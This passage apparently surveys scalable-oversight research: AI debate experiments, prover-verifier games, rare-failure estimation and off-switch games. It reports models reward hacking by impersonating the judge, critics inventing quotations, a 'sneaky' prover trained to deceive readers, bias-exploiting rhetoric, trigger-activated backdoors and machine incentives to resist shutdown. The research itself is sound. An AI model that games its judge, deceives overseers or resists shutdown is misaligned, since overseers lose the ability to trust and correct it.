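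In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team then added a round of counter-arguments. Professional writers earned a bonus when a judge picked their side. The 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the passage and some extracts from it. Without arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. With arguments, they scored 72.8% after the first round and 72.2% after the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arguments also made no difference when payments encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

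These judges could look things up themselves, which left the debaters less to contribute. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from the judge, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Judges questioned the debaters and stated a probability for each answer. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

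Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the passage hidden from the judge but used language models as debaters. They made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one a judge found most convincing. Both human and model judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but with a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser got stronger.

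Part of that contrast came from a poor judge. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge believed the single adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser is wrong half the time and the judge believes right and wrong advice equally often, the judge will be right only half the time, so debate only has to beat 50% accuracy to look better.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) repeated the comparison in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using a better-calibrated judge and a Llama model they had trained to debate. Debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly better verdicts. They also compared debate with a tougher alternative, double consultancy, in which the judge sees a separate argument for each answer but the advisers never respond to each other. According to *Confirmation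 bias* (2025), this was the strongest of their alternatives to debate.

### When the judge lacks skill

A debater can quote a passage the judge hasn't seen, but a judge's lack of skill is harder to make up for, because the judge still has to follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser's side was chosen at random. However, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when there was no hidden text. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites mostly negative findings from an experiment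 in which models debated code for human judges who had never programmed.

Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to use debate at all. A single adviser assigned a random side models an untrustworthy AI system, so when debate beats that baseline, it shows only that adding a second adviser limits the damage such a system can do.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer adviser, which worked out its own answer and defended it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the whole problem. The score in the table averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

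| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The debater was the stronger model in all five pairs, so a gap in general ability does not explain why debate helped in only three. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no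 measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs cannot establish a general rule. Their critic was also free to agree with the answer, and both sides could win, so the experiment tested the value of a second opinion more than the zero-sum game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak judges reached more accurate verdicts in 10 of 12 conditions when two strong models tried to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. Hearing from two capable models may therefore matter more than making them compete, at least when the models have not been trained to win.

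Results for debate may not carry over to other oversight mechanisms. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that most experiments have been designed in ways that do not generalise beyond debate, and proposes a common benchmark.

### People judging current models

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with differing prior beliefs and compared debate with a single adviser on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They found that debate helped the judges assess the claims.

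Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but changed little with a single adviser, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

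The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, few enough that chance could explain the difference between their final scores. The debate group had also started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of its improvement may reflect an unlucky start. A majority vote among several judges who had read the same debate did better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, but letting judges discuss the debate added nothing.

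Model judges did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate made it slightly less accurate. These results matter because models would have to give most of the verdicts in training.

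Irving and colleagues had modelled the judge as limited but free of error. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when judges do make errors. In the study, 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. Ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect, because the study used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one model judge. But training a model for thousands of steps on a judge's verdicts similarly selects for rhetoric that sways the judge.

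Telling the truth gives a speaker some advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured this advantage for single persuaders rather than debaters and found that it was smaller for language models than for people. The study suggests that the advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. If so, debate would rely less on the judge to notice a lie and more on the opponent to expose it.

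### Training models to win

In most of the experiments above, the debaters were people or models not trained to debate. Training models to win puts much more pressure on the judge. Anthropic (2023) described research on a design in which the judge would also learn from questions with known answers and would read the whole exchange instead of following one branch of the argument.

The most informative training experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward that human ratings supply in RLHF. The danger is reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Their experiment worked as follows:

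1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solves a competition mathematics problem.
2. A second copy criticises the solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes go to the solver, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles, but the judge never changes.

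The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one model without a critic and another with the right answers as its reward.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the right answers. The larger benefit came later in training, when accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. Without one, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Developers cannot tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers, so a method whose accuracy does not fall with more training is valuable even if its peak is only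 slightly higher.

Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one, as human raters usually do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

The critics did not become honest. In early runs they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without such a limit critics would probably exploit the judge by default. Even critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to quibble. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy.

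The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, so when the solution is correct, the critic can gain only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with the right answers, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the truth, but it improved only slowly. Debate in this form produces a more accurate solver, which is the part users would see, but gives no reason to trust the critic.

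In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. The difference may come from the tasks, which Wells's model could mostly solve before training.

It is unclear how much the competition itself contributes. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each of 28 questions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 critiques of each solution, and then selecting the ones that did best with a judge. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most effective critiques gave no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Their result deserves more weight, although it came from preliminary runs, because they actually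 trained the models, and selecting from a fixed set of samples cannot show how a solver and a critic adapt to each other over thousands of updates.

Kenton and colleagues present their result as evidence that training a model with debate is feasible, and note that debate takes more training steps and makes training harder to run. They do not report using it to train a released Gemini model.

### A first test of prover-estimator debate

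Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, has had one small test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, to debate QuALITY passages. A stronger commercial model replaced the human judge.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave every subclaim a probability near 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Its subclaims were often barely related to the claim they were meant to support.

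Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theorem do not translate into something that ordinary training can learn, and that scale is not the only reason. Their experiment cannot support the claim about scale, because their prover hardly changed and so does not show where successful training would lead. They list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels instead of on the game's payoffs, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The result does support the concern that training may not reach the equilibrium.

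### Training a model to give answers that others can check

Debate adds an opponent to help the judge. Another approach, also from interactive proofs, trains the model to write answers that are easier to check. Anil and colleagues (2021) brought this approach into machine learning in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* by letting both the prover and the verifier learn.

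Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it to language models at OpenAI. They wanted to counter a loss of legibility, meaning how clear and easy to check a model's reasoning is. They trained three kinds of model in turn:

- a small verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct;
- a "helpful" prover, which learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts;
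- a "sneaky" prover, which learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. People who had played no part in the training also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure. This is good evidence that a small model can stand in for a human reader. But the same people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The method's safety depends on the developer deploying the helpful prover and on that model continuing to behave as it did in training.

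Making a model's answers easier to check can reduce their accuracy, a loss that researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to translate its solution into a form that is easier to check. Legibility appeared to improve without loss of accuracy, but the researchers had not yet tested this with human readers. However clear the translation is, it is useful only if it describes the same reasoning as the original solution.

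#### Proofs for individual answers

A learned verifier can be wrong. Amit and colleagues, in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), instead proposed self-proving models, which have to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the model itself as the prover. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier checks each answer when the model gives it.

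Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 84 is 6, and supplies the numbers 3 and −1 as a proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 84, and that 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model had claimed 12, the first check would have failed because 12 does not divide 30. If it had claimed 3, it could not have supplied a proof, because adding and subtracting multiples of 30 and 84 always gives a multiple of 6.

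The guarantee comes from the verifier, so it holds however badly training went. A poorly trained model will often fail to prove its answer, but it cannot get a false answer accepted. But somebody has to write the verifier, and nobody knows how to write one for questions such as whether a piece of legal advice is sound.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier too, which extends the idea to problems without a handwritten check. They study when the equilibria of the training game correspond to valid proof systems. As with debate, the guarantee depends on training reaching such an equilibrium.

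### Which predictions have been tested

The table sets the main claims behind debate against these experiments.

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Hearing both sides improves a judge's verdict | Supported when the judge cannot see the evidence; mixed when the judge can see it but lacks skill |
| Training a model to win debates makes its answers more accurate | Supported for mathematics, with weaker models as judges |
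| Honesty is the best strategy for every player | Not supported for the critics in the mathematics experiments, though their rules differed from those in the theorems |
| Prover-estimator debate defeats obfuscated arguments | Not tested |
| The judge's work grows very slowly as the full argument gets longer | Not tested on long arguments; most judges read the entire exchange |
| Debate works on questions that no person can answer | Not tested |

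The last claim is the hardest to test, because researchers need to know the right answer to tell whether a judge has found it. They therefore give a weak judge a question that a stronger one could settle, and hope that the result also holds for questions whose answers they can't check. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their result extends to such tasks, where it may be harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. They also point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, whereas people and a far more capable AI system would not.

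## Complexity theory: estimating rare failures and proving limits

Debate helps a judge assess a model's answers, but the judge may never see a failure that occurs once in a billion requests. Testers who try a million random requests have about a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and they would need about three billion for a 95% chance. Such failures still matter because a deployed model may handle far more requests than its testers tried, and because users may find and share a rare input that triggers the failure.

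The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to estimate the chance of such failures from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It relies on heuristic arguments, checkable estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone shows a link between them.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already reason this way informally. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make the practice precise. If nothing is known about how events A and B are related, the default estimate is

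P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about one number in 190 would start a twin pair. But a large prime x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with similar corrections for other divisors, this raises the estimate by about 30%, to roughly one in 145.

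The first estimate can also be completely wrong. Applied to x and x + 1, the same rule predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, but 2 and 3 are the only pair because one of the two numbers is always even. A heuristic argument is easier to produce than a proof because it has to include only the links found so far, while a proof has to rule out every link that could change the answer. The heuristic argument is therefore open to revision if another link is found.

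Christiano and colleagues also work through a small logic circuit with three input bits. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate gates is 1, and each of those gates is 1 with probability 3/8. The gates share an input and usually agree, so the true probability that the output is 1 is 25%. Treating the gates as independent gives 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. A better estimate has to track the correlation between the gates, but a large circuit has far too many correlations to track them all.

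Christiano and colleagues wanted a general program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of its value. They listed six properties the program should have, such as keeping its guess unchanged when given an irrelevant argument, but knew of no program with all six. Their best attempt often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

True arguments could mislead even a perfect program. Suppose three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can exploit this, much as a debater can mislead a judge with true statements.

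Analyzing a model could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Testers could estimate the three probabilities from about three million samples, but would need about 10^18 to observe the catastrophe itself.

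### The no-coincidence conjecture

This approach works only if a model's surprising behaviour has an explanation that a computer can use. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, proposes a version that could be proved or refuted.

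It concerns reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and define the coincidence as

P(C): there is no x such that x and C(x) both end in n zeros.

The conjecture is that a polynomial-time verifier V exists with two properties:

- For every C with P(C) true, there is an explanation π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
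- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

In other words, every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a computer can check, and for nearly all random circuits the checker accepts no explanation.

The property is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. The chance that none does is about e^-1024, or 10^-445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

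If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that a correct "no" to an NP question always has a short proof, just as a correct "yes" does. Neyman's version is much weaker because V may make mistakes on some circuits.

The conjecture remains open, and UK AISI lists proving it as a research problem. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. He still thinks researchers could find a verifier that probably works. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that a weak form of the conjecture, with one extra assumption, implies much stronger forms. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline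 for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes certain wide neural networks as another setting for studying the conjecture.

The centre sees a trained network as a similar coincidence, since it performs far better on its training data than one with random weights would. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the centre might lose confidence that networks can be fully explained and change direction. A proof would be less decisive, because it would show that explanations exist for one family of circuits, but not that anyone could find them or that they exist for trained networks.

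### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several ways of estimating the small probability that a model, given a random input, will rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The tests used three transformers (the kind of network behind modern chatbots), with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code ending in a colon.

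For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find each token's true frequency, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | Favours input tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately | Better of the two importance sampling methods on smaller models |
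| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | Changes one input token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations that matter | Better of the two on larger models |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splits the model's internal states into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent | Third |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |

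Importance sampling deliberately samples a rare event more often than it would naturally occur, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a search makes the triggering inputs a million times more likely. An event with a probability of one in a billion then occurs about once in 1,000 runs. Counting each occurrence as a millionth of one gives the right estimate.

The third method applies the presumption of independence and does not require finding a triggering input. It recombines the parts of 65,000 internal states into about 4.3 billion artificial states, which is enough to estimate very small probabilities if the parts are independent.

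Wu and Hilton remained interested in such methods even though importance sampling performed better, because a search for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability. Importance sampling also adds little as a way to make models safer. Using it to reduce the chance of a failure amounts to adversarial training, in which engineers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them.

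The scoring in this experiment favoured methods that often return zero. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the worst mistake to make when estimating the probability of a dangerous failure.

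Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a large set of possible internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one state in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. This method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer overestimates to underestimates.

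All these experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could block. The failures people worry about involve long answers or sequences of actions, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic in this respect.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the centre adopted a more specific goal, called the matching sampling principle. Estimating a network's average output from s random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by s. The principle is that every type of network has a "mechanistic" method that does at least as well on average in about the same computing time. The method is allowed to use an explanation of the particular network that is about as long as the network itself.

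The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 input bits, a first analysis suggests an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would put it at 100 divided by 2^20, or about 0.0001, because the tests cover only those 100 inputs. Even if the network always outputs 1, the method can't extend that result to the untested inputs without an explanation of why it holds. This restriction guards against a model that behaves well only when tested.

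The clearest result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which UK AISI's Alignment Project helped to fund, presents a method that is more efficient than sampling in theory and in experiments when the layers are wide. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and more complex correlations layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

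However, the weights are random, as they are before training starts. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its summary of the paper, the centre compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder. By late 2025 the centre had made only partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, the largest trained model that the centre's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

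The full plan, which one of its researchers describes in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), has four steps:

1. Watch training and record new structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn these records into an explanation that the estimation method can use.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on realistic inputs.
4. Train the model to make that estimate smaller.

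The researcher admits that the centre doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" for finding and using structure, and says that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". The last step also has a problem familiar from RLHF. Training will favour weights that make the estimate small, so the estimate has to stay accurate even for a model selected to exploit its errors.

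### Limits on agreement and on finding circuits

Complexity theorists can also prove that some goals are achievable and others are out of reach. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson considered two honest, rational people who start from the same prior beliefs but have seen different evidence. He asked how much they must say to each other to agree on the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1. He proved that they can agree within ε with high probability by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much evidence each has. For agreement within 0.1, that is on the order of 100 bits.

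Aran Nayebi extended this line of work to alignment, first in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and later in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree within ε on each of M objectives, with probability at least 1 − δ. He proved a lower bound on the communication this takes. Once either M or N is large enough, some communication overhead is unavoidable no matter how rational the agents are or how much computing power they have, because the bound applies to the information they must exchange.

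*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* concludes that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable. This conclusion assumes that every agent must agree on every objective. A system that helps one person with a tax return doesn't need such agreement, and RLHF doesn't require raters to reach it. The theorem is therefore a reason to choose a short list of objectives, and it doesn't show that useful alignment is impossible. Nayebi has himself argued that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, is among the few objectives that remain feasible under the theorem.

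A second set of limits concerns interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network responsible for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) studied how hard circuits are to find in multilayer perceptrons. One version of the problem asks for the smallest set of neurons that can produce the network's output on its own. An exhaustive search through sets of ten neurons in a network of 1,000 would have to check about 2.6 × 10^23 sets.

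They proved that many such problems are intractable, and that several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. Some less ambitious questions are tractable. The hardness results assume, as is standard, that P and NP differ. They also depend on requiring a method to work for every possible network, including ones that no training run would produce.

### Worst cases and trained networks

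The usual objection to such results is that trained networks may be much easier than the worst case. Timetabling is intractable in general, yet schools produce timetables every year because real timetabling problems have helpful structure. Training might likewise favour networks with circuits that researchers can find. This possibility matters a great deal for the Alignment Research Center's work, because its best results are for random networks and the hardness theorems are for the worst possible ones, while trained networks are neither.

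Someone may deliberately make a network hard to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. The Alignment Research Center accepts that ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone did this to a model's weights, so it wants to watch training as well as examine the finished model. Cryptographers have related results about backdoors. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the centre granted that a single pathological example might interest only theorists, but said that it mattered for the centre's own research.

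How well the reply works depends on who the adversary is. An outsider who supplies a finished model can hide things in it, and the buyer has not seen the training. A developer who trains its own model controls the process and has no reason to scramble the weights. The model itself could also be the adversary, if it learns to behave well except when it detects a rare signal that it is no longer being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for this by drawing test inputs from a distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, however small. But if the signal is a secret 256-bit password, the estimated chance of a failure on random inputs could be as low as 2^-256, and anyone who knew the password could still trigger the failure at will.

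## Game theory: machines that are uncertain what people want

Debate and mechanistic estimation both try to catch a model that behaves badly, while assistance games start earlier, with the goal that designers give the machine. In an assistance game, the machine's only goal is to get a person what she wants. At first it does not know what that is, so it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction.

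### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game that researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot:

- **Private information.** A random draw fixes what the person wants, written θ ("theta"). She sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possibility is.
- **Moves.** In each round, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and each sees what the other did.
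- **Shared payoff.** Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

The robot's reward depends on the person's preferences, θ, which it cannot observe, so whatever she does is evidence about them. The robot works out how likely her action would be under each possible θ and updates its beliefs accordingly. If she makes coffee every morning, it should conclude that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

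An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but it assumes that they act as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person benefits when the robot understands their goals, so they have an incentive to act in ways that reveal those goals, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains.

Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that concluded from this that she prefers staples would make 90 of them, bringing the total to 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. So the best demonstration is not always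 what an expert would do when working alone.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit for robots that read a person's actions as if she were working alone. Such a robot can't become certain of her goal if every best action for that goal is also a best action for another goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single actor with incomplete information. This problem is much easier to solve than a general game of this kind, but it can still be very hard. Using the best pair also requires the players to coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ, which the paper concedes is infeasible in reality.

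### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, a machine considering an action can act immediately without consulting a person, switch itself off, or defer to her by telling her its plan and letting her either allow the action or switch the machine off.

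Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action only when it is good.

The machine defers because her decision gives it information it lacks. If the switch instead shut the machine down at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to act.

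People do make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, a machine that favours acting defers only if the person's chance of error is lower than its own. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more confident.

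| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

A machine is sometimes right to refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. Most of their analysis of human error uses Boltzmann rationality, a model of choice in which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

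Designers could make a machine defer more by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but this would make the person worse off. If an action is 99% likely to be good and she errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.8. A machine built to believe the action is only 60% likely to be good would defer and lose 0.4 on average. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a machine that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

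The game also leaves out any loss from taking up the person's attention. At 99% confidence, deferring adds at most 0.1 to the expected payoff, so a delay that reduces the payoff by more than that removes the incentive to defer.

### What if the machine's model is wrong?

The result assumes that the machine's beliefs are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error can make them unsound. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, and a safe action is always worth 1. The person knows the value of the risky action and tells the machine what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the machine calculate +54 when the true value is −50.

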